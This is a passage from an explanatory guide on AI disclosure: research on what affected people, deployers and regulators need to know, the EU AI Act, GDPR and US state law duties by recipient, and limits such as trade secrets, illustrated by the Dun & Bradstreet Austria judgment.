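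Role lists are also more practical because they take less work and are easier to audit. A discloser would have to fill in 90 cells to describe what ten recipients know. An auditor can check whether the discloser wrote something for each role, but can't easily check a claim about what job applicants believe.

A requirement that seems easy to audit may be hard to apply if it doesn't describe the reader. IEEE 7001, a 2022 engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets six levels of transparency for users and presents them as measurable and testable. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40 people who design or build such systems and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of three levels in one of two scenarios from the standard, either content moderation on a video site or credit scoring. Only four thought the level was appropriate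 for the scenario, eleven thought it was appropriate under certain conditions, and seven thought it was not appropriate.

One interviewee couldn't say whether a system met the level that calls for "accessible information including scenarios and general principles of operation", because the standard didn't describe the users or what they might need to know. This is a good objection, since an auditor would have the same difficulty. The study is less informative about what users need, because all the interviewees were on the design side and most worked for small companies.

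A sensible compromise is to use a role list to check that no group is missing, and to fill in the nine cells only for recipients likely to misunderstand the disclosure. The discloser can make the cells easier to audit by recording the evidence for each entry, such as "five of eight applicants expected the software to reply to them".

### Ways of learning what people need

Interviews are the best way to find out why somebody wants a fact, because the interviewer can ask. Balayn and colleagues interviewed 71 people at ten private companies that build or use large language models, for 45 minutes on average. They asked about people's work and concerns about harm before asking about "explainability" and "transparency". Participants most often mentioned needing to know the reasons for the model's design (53%) and the rationale behind an output (47%). About a fifth mentioned the handling of customer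 data.

The order of the questions mattered. Developers discussed customers' data access rights when describing how they train and test models, but not when the topic was transparency. Participants also used "transparency", "explainability" and "accountability" loosely until someone asked them what they meant. Balayn and colleagues recommend that future studies also ask about information needs without using those terms. For example, a discloser could ask a benefits adviser what happened in the last case that went badly and what the adviser had to find out.

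Interviews are a poor way to measure how common a need is. Balayn and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and referrals, so the percentages describe those 71 people and may not hold for the industry. Interviewees can also report only the needs they are aware of.

Workshops produce a wider range of questions because participants respond to each other. *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues, 2024) describes two workshops on draft EU rules that would require organisations to tell people when they are dealing with AI or looking at deepfakes. Sixteen participants moved between flip charts headed who, what, when, where, why and how, writing questions and voting on each other's. They produced 149 distinct questions in sessions of about an hour and a half.

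All 16 participants were students or researchers, and nine specialised in computer science or engineering. Some of their questions, such as where to label content, would be useful to a discloser. Others, such as "Why should people care about this?", are for lawmakers or researchers to answer. A workshop produces only the questions its participants think of, so inviting the wrong people can result in a long list that omits what recipients need. Confident participants may also influence the rest, though El Ali and colleagues reduced this risk by having people write their questions individually.

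Intermediaries are often easier to bring together than the people they help. *Humans in the contestability loop* (2026) describes a project with social counsellors who might have to contest the results of a welfare fraud detection system. The researchers analysed the counsellors' information needs, turned them into requirements, and designed and evaluated rough and more finished versions of an interface. Working in stages helps because people find it easier to criticise something concrete than to imagine a disclosure from scratch.

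Ranking tasks show what people would put first when they can't have everything. In *This is Transparency to Me*, a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Luria (2022) asked 30 social media users to arrange cards with topics about the algorithms that choose what people see, by how important it was to know about each one. Participants cared most about how platforms collect and use their personal data, what control they have, and where the data goes outside the platform. They cared little about the algorithm's goals, who benefits from it, or technical details.

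A topic can rank low for several reasons, which Luria could tell apart only because participants explained their choices aloud. Many ranked the algorithm's goals low because they thought they already knew them. One said of the question about who benefits, "I already know that". Participants also doubted that a platform would answer honestly, and they skipped technical details partly because they expected not to understand them. A discloser that saw only the rankings might assume readers weren't interested and drop all these topics, when some readers needed a clearer explanation or a reason to believe it.

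The result about goals also conflicts with Schmude and colleagues' finding that people who saw a system as risky asked why an organisation wanted it. The most likely reason is that a social media company's motive seems obvious, since it wants to sell advertising, while a public employment agency might want to help more people, cut costs or justify withdrawing support. Luria's results are therefore weak evidence for leaving the purpose out of a public agency's disclosure.

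A choice experiment is a more demanding form of ranking. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 1,919 US job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. The systems differed in their error rate, in who made the decision, and in whether they offered an explanation, an appeal, an opt-out and an independent bias audit. This design can measure how much accuracy people would give up for the right to appeal, which a list of priorities can't. But the researchers choose the features, so the experiment can't reveal a need they overlooked, and people who prefer a system with explanations may not use them.

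Observing real appeals and requests avoids the problem of hypothetical questions. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues studied how people in rural India and US cities follow up on and contest decisions about housing and, in India, land. They found that research on contesting AI decisions is disconnected from how people contest decisions in practice, and they highlight the open-ended support involved. A discloser who writes a letter with only the recipient in mind may overlook a helper, who may need the case number, the rule applied and permission to act for the recipient.

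Observation also has gaps, because people who never learned that a system was involved, or who gave up, don't appear in a file of appeals. Those who do appear could act only on the information they had, so the file can't directly show what they would have done with more. A new system has no appeals, though records from the process it replaces may help. For organisations with existing records, the easiest approach is probably to read 50 recent complaints and note what people asked, what staff had to look up, and which appeals failed because of a missing document or a missed deadline.

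### Needs that people can't state

Schmude and colleagues' interview design shows how much people leave out of their own questions. For the first 15 minutes, participants asked whatever they liked about the system. For the next 15, they also had a shortened version of the XAI Question Bank.

Before seeing the list, participants asked about errors, limits and the personal characteristics the employment system considered. Most questions about the training data and all seven about the reliability of the predictions came only after they saw it. Several participants said at the end that they still didn't understand everything relevant but couldn't say what was missing.

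Similar gaps appear among professionals. Some companies in the study by Balayn and colleagues were using AI systems without knowing what harms they might cause, and their staff recognised that they couldn't ask for information about those harms. Only 2% of the 71 participants, or about one person, mentioned measures of fairness. Balayn and colleagues conclude that stated needs alone can't determine what organisations should have to disclose. A regulator investigating discrimination will need fairness measures even if few people ask for them.

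Luria's participants were not very concerned about posts that the algorithm hid from them. They may not have minded, but it is also hard for people to worry about posts they have never seen.

Showing people a list of possible items helps, but they may simply copy from it. Schmude and colleagues counted 187 questions about the technical features of the two systems, more than in any other category, and many of these came from the list. One participant read out a question about the sample size of the training data. Another said, "The sample size of the data, I assume, is large enough?" The second participant was asking whether the data was good enough for the job, which a number alone wouldn't answer.

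An analyst can reduce the problem by running the interview in the same two stages and recording separately what people ask before and after they see the list. Each time someone picks a question from the list, the analyst can follow up with "What would you do if you knew?"

People may also ask for one kind of help when they need another. Job seekers in *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) wanted a score for how well they matched a job, the reasons for that score, and specific advice on improving. Much research on explaining AI decisions is meant to provide this sort of advice. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), the standard approach in machine learning is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as two more years of experience.

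Advice of this kind assumes the decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) points out that someone who contests a decision believes it was wrong, and so needs evidence of a mistake. An employer that gave job seekers only what they asked for could leave wrongly rejected applicants with a list of courses to take and no way to find the mistake.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a lender tells an applicant that her credit history is too short and her debts are too high for her income. The lender has explained its decision, but to contest it she would need to check the data, test whether different figures would change the result, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The paper proposes letting people try altered inputs, which would not require the lender to reveal how the model works. Few applicants would think to ask for this, because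 few know it is possible.

Experts can sometimes identify these needs on other people's behalf, but they also overlook things. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers used questionnaires and follow-up interviews to ask experts about explanations that a bank might give customers under the GDPR. The experts judged the explanations inadequate for understanding a decision, checking that it was lawful and fair, or contesting it. But they raised no concerns in the questionnaires about a conflict of interest between the bank and its customers, and the researchers had to bring it up in the interviews.

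### Liking a disclosure and being able to use it

People's reactions to a draft disclosure are usually easier to collect than evidence that it works. The user test by Norval and colleagues, which compared an exercise app's technical files with a redesigned version, illustrates the difference. The 123 participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks. They used both versions in random order and tried to answer three questions with each: when they had accepted the terms of service, how far they had run in a particular session, and why they had seen a particular advert.

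| Measure | Technical files | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Median usability score, out of 100 | 25 | 87.5 |
| Median score, version seen first | 32.5 | 80 |
| The same, people with little or no technical knowledge | 25 | 72.5 |
| The same, people with advanced technical knowledge | 43.75 | 80 |
| Median questions answered, out of three | 2 | 3 |
| Median questions answered and "very certain" | 1 | 3 |

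The last two rows also cover only the version each participant saw first, so practice with the other version can't explain the difference. Technical knowledge made the files easier to use, but even people with that knowledge rated the redesign much higher.

Because both versions held the same information, these results support better presentation but don't show which information to include. The researchers also chose the three questions, and these don't match what participants said they wanted. Participants most often ranked making sure that a company stores no unwanted data among their top three reasons, but none of the questions asked them to look for such data. Finding unwanted data is harder than finding a date, because the reader has to know what the company could hold and notice anything that shouldn't be there.

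The ranking was mostly hypothetical, since only 22 of the 123 had ever requested their data from an organisation. People who do make requests may have different reasons, such as a legal dispute.

The test also relied on participants' confidence in their own answers, and Schmude and colleagues' interviews suggest that confidence is a poor measure of understanding. After half an hour of questions and answers, nine of their participants felt more confident about their decision, but only four thought they understood the system better, and six thought they understood it less well. Some of those six may have learned a good deal, including how much they had been missing, so a fall in self-rated understanding isn't necessarily a bad sign. One participant asked for the researcher's judgment instead: "Would you have said yes to this system?"

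To find out whether a disclosure works, a discloser has to give people a task with a right answer. Suppose a bank wants to test its refusal letters. It could give each participant an invented applicant's payslips and a letter based on the wrong income, then count how many find the mistake and can say where to send an appeal and by what date. To separate content from presentation, it would need four versions of the letter:

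- the current content in the current layout;
- the current content in a new layout;
- the current content plus the recorded income and the appeal deadline, in the current layout;
- the expanded content in the new layout.

Norval and colleagues' comparison was equivalent to the first two. If the new layout helps only when the letter includes the recorded income, the bank learns that the missing fact was the main obstacle. Participants might well prefer the new layout in either case.

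The choice of participants matters as much as the task. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students could stand in for doctors in some studies because they share formal medical knowledge. They are more doubtful about testing loan explanations on people who lack the personal knowledge of real applicants. Someone who has never worried about a refusal may read the letter more calmly, or less carefully, than someone who needs the money this month. A debt advice charity could help the bank recruit people who have had that worry.

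Even a good test covers only the facts someone thought to include, so it helps to note beside each need whether a recipient volunteered it, chose it from a list or showed it in a real appeal, or an expert inferred it. If a need rests only on an expert's opinion, a few recipients should try to use the information before the discloser commits to providing it. If recipients keep asking for something the experts consider useless, the analyst should ask those recipients how they plan to use it.

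## What the law requires each recipient to be told

The law requires a disclosure to include some information whether or not any recipient asks for it. This legal minimum differs by recipient. In the EU it also depends on the date, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the AI Act's duties. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026.

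### Reading a duty in six parts

Laws mix duties to disclose with duties to test, log and supervise, often in the same article. For each duty to disclose, the analyst should write down:

1. who must provide the information;
2. who must receive it;
3. what it must contain;
4. when the recipient must get it;
5. what form it must take;
6. what the recipient may do next.

The article that creates a duty often answers only some of these questions. The analyst can look for the rest elsewhere in the law, and where no law gives an answer, has to work one out from the recipient's purpose. It also helps to note when the duty starts to apply, which may be years after the law itself came into force.

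According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of certain high-risk systems to inform people when those systems make decisions about them or help make those decisions. The duty covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so it would cover the city's housing benefit system.

| Part | What Article 26(11) provides | For the city |
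|---|---|---|
| Who tells | The deployer | The city, even if a vendor built the system |
| Who receives | People subject to the use of the system | Every claimant the system scores |
| What | That they are subject to its use | At least one sentence |
| When | Nothing | Best on the application form, and again in the decision letter |
| Form | Nothing | Whatever claimants already read, on paper or online |
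| What next | Nothing | Ask for an explanation, complain to a regulator, or appeal |

Using the system triggers the duty, whatever the result, so the city has to inform the claimants it approves as well as those it refuses. An analyst who thought only about appeals would overlook the approved claimants.

Article 26(11) sets no deadline for its notice, though lawmakers set one in Article 26(7), which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Recital 93, which helps explain the Act but is not binding, recommends that the Article 26(11) notice give the system's purpose, the type of decision, and the person's right to an explanation.

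The right to an explanation comes from Article 86. Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. Neither an explanation nor a complaint will overturn a refusal, so the claimant needs the ordinary benefits appeal under national law. The city should mention that appeal in the notice, even though the AI Act doesn't require it.

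### Affected persons

The GDPR already applies to almost any AI system that uses personal data. An organisation that collects data from someone must inform them at the time (Article 13). If it gets the data from elsewhere, it must inform them within a reasonable period, at most a month (Article 14). People can also request access to their data (Article 15), and the organisation normally has a month to answer. The information must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language (Article 12).

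If an organisation makes decisions by automated means alone, and they have legal or similarly significant effects, Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require it to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that this amounts to a right to an explanation.

It is less clear which systems the rule covers. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of a training course on AI and data protection law, discusses the court's earlier *Schufa* judgment. The court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when another company draws strongly on it to decide whether to make a contract. The rule can therefore still apply when a human theoretically has a say. The city should find out how often its caseworkers depart from the score before it assumes that they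 make the decisions.

GDPR duties fall on whoever controls the particular use of the data. A person whose records trained the model has to ask the organisation responsible for the training, and a claimant has to ask the city. A good disclosure lists which organisation answers which questions.

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for cases that the GDPR doesn't reach. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* reads this as narrower than the GDPR right, because the deployer doesn't have to explain the logic behind the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision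 effectively. The narrower reading is closer to the words of the article. But an explanation doesn't seem "meaningful" to a refused claimant if it doesn't help them decide whether to appeal, so a deployer would be sensible to follow BEUC's reading.

American lenders have had a similar duty since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The notice is normally due within 30 days of a completed application. Bell and colleagues point out that the duty covers refusals by AI systems, and that the reasons often come from a standard list of codes, such as "U4: Too many recently opened accounts with balances".

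A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender relied on a credit report. The lender must then name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that they can request a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also give the score and the main factors that lowered it. These requirements are much better than Article 26(11) at telling recipients what they can do next. An applicant who reads "too many recently opened accounts" can get the report and have any account that isn't theirs removed.

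### People who interact with AI or see its output

Article 50 of the AI Act covers people even if no decision is made about them. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission has adopted guidelines on how to follow it.

| Who tells | What | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | That they are dealing with AI | It is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
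| Provider of a system that generates content | A machine-readable mark that the content is artificial | Standard editing aids |
| Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | That the system is in use | Some law enforcement uses |
| Deployer that makes a deepfake | That the content is artificial | Some law enforcement uses; lighter rules for evident art and satire |
| Deployer that publishes AI text on matters of public interest | That the text is artificial | A human reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

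People must get this information in a clear and accessible form by the time they first interact with the system or see the content. For example, the law firm William Fry suggests that a video game that tracks players' emotions could show a notice before play begins, and make the notice especially clear if children are playing.

The machine-readable mark is unusual because its first recipient is software. A person who sees a generated photograph learns nothing from the mark unless a platform or browser detects it and shows a label. A provider that wants viewers to benefit therefore also has to consider what platforms need.

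The exception for edited text matters to the author in the earlier example, whose readers might think less of an article with an AI label. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the duty doesn't apply if the text has had meaningful human review and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Most magazines that edit their articles properly could use this exception and decide for themselves what to tell readers.

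Article 50 doesn't give people a way to act on the information they receive. For example, someone who learns that they are talking to a chatbot has no right under the article to speak to a person instead. If a person is available, the notice should include how to reach them.

### Deployers and downstream developers

A deployer is usually a recipient before it is a discloser. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". Among other things, the instructions must give:

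- the system's intended purpose;
- its accuracy, how the provider measured it, and what could reduce it;
- foreseeable uses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- its performance for particular groups, "when appropriate";
- how to interpret the output, and what human oversight the system needs;
- how to collect and read the logs, where relevant.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act is one of the more useful duties for an analyst because it specifies what the recipient needs the information for. The information must let deployers interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. Deployers must also use this information when they carry out a data protection impact assessment.

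The qualification "when appropriate" could cause problems. If a vendor supplies only an overall accuracy figure, the city won't be able to tell a disability charity how often the system misjudges disabled claimants. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out that an organisation can't disclose information it doesn't have. The city should work out what its recipients need before it signs the contract, and require the vendor to supply it.

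If a bank, for example, adapts a fraud detection system to assess credit risk, a use the original provider didn't intend, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties that involves. Under Article 25, as the Omnibus amended it, the original provider must give the bank technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

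General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own rules. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out different disclosures for different recipients:

| Recipient | What the model's provider must give | When |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities | Technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results | On request |
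| Developers who intend to build the model into a system | Information on capabilities and limitations, and the items in Annex XII | Kept available and up to date |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training | Published |

The law requires disclosure in layers. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two layers unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the training summary.

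Annex XII lists items such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, maximum input size, licence and acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. The EU's Model Documentation Form puts them into a standard layout. Most of these items would help an engineer connect the model to other software. A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients would also need to know how reliably the model answers medical questions in the languages its patients speak, which the annex doesn't list. The hospital could argue that it should get this information, because Article 53 separately requires that developers get a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

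The public summary follows a template from the AI Office. Under the template, larger providers name the top 10% of the websites they collected data from, ranked by the amount of content taken. The owner of a major newspaper will probably find its site on the list, but a photographer with a small website probably won't, and can't tell from its absence whether the provider took content from the site.

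### Authorities, the public and researchers

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system from Annex III. The duty covers public bodies, companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority. The assessment must name the categories of people the system is likely to affect and describe the arrangements for complaints, so a good deal of the work can be used for both the assessment and the stakeholder analysis. Under the Omnibus, a deployer can also refer to its data protection assessment where the two assessments overlap.

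The public gets less information. Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. Most of the database is open to everyone. An authority's entry includes a summary of its impact assessment, which a resident could use to ask the city about a risk it had identified, though probably not to contest a particular refusal.

The Omnibus also reduced what providers must publish in the database when they decide that a system on the high-risk list doesn't pose a significant risk. They must still register the system and name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds. National authorities can ask for the full assessment. The change saves providers little work, since they must write the assessment anyway, and makes it harder for journalists and civil society groups to spot doubtful exemptions.

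Authorities mostly get information by requesting it. Data protection and market surveillance authorities both have wide powers to do so, and in some cases market surveillance authorities can obtain datasets and source code. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* notes that the law seldom specifies the type of document, but the content must match the version of the system in use. If a hospital replaces the model in a diagnostic tool and forgets to update the documentation, the authority may order safeguards for a model the hospital no longer uses.

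When the AI Office requests information about a system that it supervises, it must state the legal basis, what it wants, the deadline and the purpose, so the discloser doesn't have to guess why it is asking. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the equality regulator in the example of the blind job applicant, can now ask the market surveillance authority for documents that exist under the AI Act. The authority must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

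Researchers have a right of access to data under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Article 40 applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to study the city's benefit system or an employer's hiring tool. A national regulator vets the researchers and sends the company a request on their behalf. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data, show that they need it to study systemic risks, and publish their results free of charge. The detailed rules have applied since 29 October 2025. The company must also explain how its recommendation algorithms work if the regulator or the Commission asks.

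### What the new dates mean for a disclosure planned now

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12 to 15 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market then, 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; for marking by systems already on the market then, 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 26 and 27, for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
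| AI Act, Articles 13 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Reed Smith adds that the authorities could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models and on transparency in August 2026.

Article 86 is missing from the table because its date is uncertain. The Omnibus didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A deployer could reasonably argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. A claimant's lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. Until a court settles this, a deployer would be wise to have an answer ready.

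The postponed rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's recitals, this exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. Public authorities and the providers that supply them must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system's design has not changed.

If the city starts using its benefit system in March 2027, it may not have to send the notice in Article 26(11) until August 2030, unless a significant redesign requires it sooner. A private lender that starts using its system in the same month might never have to send one if it doesn't change the design. The GDPR applies to both from the first day of use.

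The city should still plan for the full set of duties now. It is in a much better position to get the vendor's accuracy figures and known limitations before it buys the system than three years later. It has to design an application form and a decision letter anyway, so adding a sentence about the AI system at that stage takes little extra work. The private lender has less legal reason to do this, but it should record when the provider first marketed the system and what has changed since. Otherwise it won't be able to show that the exemption applies.

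### State laws in the United States

Four recent state measures differ mainly in whom they require the discloser to inform.

| Law | The public | State authorities | People affected by decisions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Incident reports and risk summaries | Nothing | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, automated decision rules | Nothing | Risk assessment information, from April 2028 | Notice before use, explanation on request | In force; businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply on automated decisions |
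| New York, RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | Incident reports | Nothing | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Nothing | Not the main recipients | Information about automated decisions and adverse outcomes | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer must publish a report when it releases such a model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

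New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer covered by both laws would do best to prepare one incident record that it can complete within 72 hours and send to both states.

California's automated decision rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Before a business uses the technology, it must tell people what the technology is for, how it works, and what rights they have to opt out or ask for more information. If someone asks afterwards, the business must explain the technology's logic and how it used the output in their case.

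Colorado's law is the least settled. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader act from 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law gives consumers information and other rights when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains that the state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify the disclosures. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in court. The legal news site LawFuel reported in mid-2026 that the state could not enforce it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and that law firms were advising clients to prepare for January anyway.

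Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome is worth using in stakeholder lists even outside the state. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the definition includes a materially worse price or other term, as well as reduced access to a service. It therefore covers a borrower who gets a loan at a materially higher interest rate, whom a list of only "refused applicants" would leave out.

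The laws also differ in how much a system must contribute to a decision before they apply. Suppose an employer's software ranks applicants before a recruiter chooses whom to interview. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply if the decision is solely automated, although *Schufa* broadened this. California's rules apply if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's apply if it materially influences the decision, and Article 26(11) applies if it assists. An employer that operates in all of these places will have to find out how its recruiters actually use the ranking. It can then tell every applicant, which is simpler than using a different notice for each threshold.

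### Why the legal list is only a minimum

The legal requirements leave out several stakeholders on the city's list. The AI Act does not require the city to send anything to the tenants' charity that helps claimants appeal, although the charity may use the information more than anyone else. The claimant's partner has rights under the GDPR if the city holds the partner's data, but not on the grounds of losing income when the city refuses the claim. SB 53 and the RAISE Act entitle people harmed by a model only to what they can read in public documents. Workers' representatives and vetted researchers are among the few who receive information on other people's behalf.

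These omissions are understandable because a legislature has to define recipients in a way that a court can apply, and "any charity that claimants happen to rely on" would be a poor definition. The city can call the charity without such a definition.

The other shortcoming is the specification gap, which isn't confined to California's law on training data. Laws usually name a category of information without describing what would make it usable. Bell and colleagues complained in 2022 that documents on AI governance told practitioners what to do but left them to work out how. That is less true now, since the EU has issued guidelines on Article 50 and a template for the training summary. But "meaningful information about the logic involved" and "the main elements of the decision" remain open to very different answers. Here are two notices the city might send, both of which would probably satisfy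 the words of Article 26(11):

- "The city uses an artificial intelligence system in connection with housing benefit decisions about you."
- "A computer system checked your claim and gave it a risk score. A caseworker then made the decision. You can ask us to explain it, and you can appeal until 14 May."

A lawyer checking the first against the article would have no reason to object, but the claimant can act only on the second. Nothing in the second is secret or expensive, and an analyst would arrive at it by asking what a refused claimant has to decide.

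The law is a better guide to what professional recipients need. Article 13 requires information that lets a deployer interpret the output, and Annex XII is specific enough to work from. The analyst can therefore follow the statute fairly closely for deployers and regulators, and should spend most of the extra effort on affected people and the organisations that help them.

### The case for stopping at the minimum

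Many companies would rather disclose what the law requires and nothing else. They have two main reasons, cost and legal exposure.

Lawmakers have recently shown some sympathy for complaints about the burden of compliance. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union acknowledges that delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Critics of Colorado's 2024 act attacked its broad scope, its burdens on businesses and the uncertainty about how to comply, and its replacement is far narrower, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). If even the mandatory duties were too heavy, voluntary additions to them look hard to justify.

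However, both reforms kept disclosure requirements. Skadden describes the new Colorado law as focused on more transparency about consequential decisions and adverse outcomes, so the legislature narrowed its regulation of AI but kept disclosure to consumers central. The Omnibus postponed Articles 13 and 26 without changing their wording. The reforms are evidence that AI regulation can be too burdensome, but only weak evidence that disclosure requirements are.

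Some items also take far more work to provide than others. An appeal deadline is already in the city's files, and adding it to a letter takes an afternoon. To report error rates for disabled claimants, the city must find out who is disabled, check a sample of decisions by hand, and repeat this work whenever the system changes. The objection is therefore a good reason to demand a clear purpose for the error rates, but not to leave out the deadline.

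The argument about legal exposure is stronger. A company that volunteers a statement can be liable if it is wrong, and in the United States a misleading claim to consumers may count as a deceptive practice. Similarly, under the AI Act, a company may decline a "simple request" for information from the AI Office, but if it replies, it faces fines for incorrect or misleading information. A published table of error rates could also give a claimant the basis for a discrimination case that nobody would otherwise have brought.

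Some of this exposure is legitimate accountability. If the system does discriminate, supporting the lawyer's case is one purpose of disclosure, and the city can't reasonably treat that as a harm to avoid. The risk of an honest mistake comes mostly from figures, forecasts and promises, such as "our system is 95% accurate" or "a human reviews every decision", which can become false after a software update or a busy month. A discloser can reduce this risk by giving the date and version for every figure and having someone check such statements whenever the system changes. If nobody has time to do that, it is better to omit a voluntary figure than to let it become outdated. Contact details, deadlines and the list of facts used in a person's case carry much less risk, and most refused claimants need them first.

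## What may be withheld, and who can see it in confidence

Some information that recipients could use would harm somebody if it were public. A lender's scoring formula could help a rival, and a list of the checks a city runs could help a dishonest claimant. Disclosers mostly rely on four grounds for withholding: trade secrets, other people's personal data, security, and the risk of cheating by the people the system assesses.

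Each ground for withholding applies only to some recipients. The risk of copying is a reason to keep the formula off a public website, but not to keep it from the lender's regulator, which doesn't compete with the lender. The analyst therefore has to decide whether to withhold each item and, if so, from whom.

### Trade secrets

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that people in the field don't generally know, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Companies argue that without this protection, rivals would copy systems they hadn't paid to develop, and nobody would have much reason to invest in new ones.

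This can justify keeping a formula from competitors, and therefore from the public, since competitors can read public websites. It doesn't justify keeping the formula from a data protection authority, whose staff have a duty of professional secrecy, or from a court, which can limit who sees a document or attends a hearing.

The person whom the system assessed is a harder case, because she needs an explanation but has no duty to keep it secret.

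### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The leading case on this conflict is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment.

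The agency had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. It went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. The agency lost in 2019 but still told her nothing more, and the Vienna authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had done enough.

CK then took the matter to Vienna's administrative court, which saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong. The score it had sent her showed very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court thought she needed at least:

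- the personal data about her that the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let her check these, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The Court answered that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and to show which of her data the agency had used. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them. A company has to explain its calculation even when it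 is complex.

The Court of Justice suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be a sufficient explanation. For example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. According to the Court, a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. Telling CK what would have changed her result would be more useful to her than the formula and reveal much less to a rival, so the conflict between explanation and secrecy is often smaller than companies claim.

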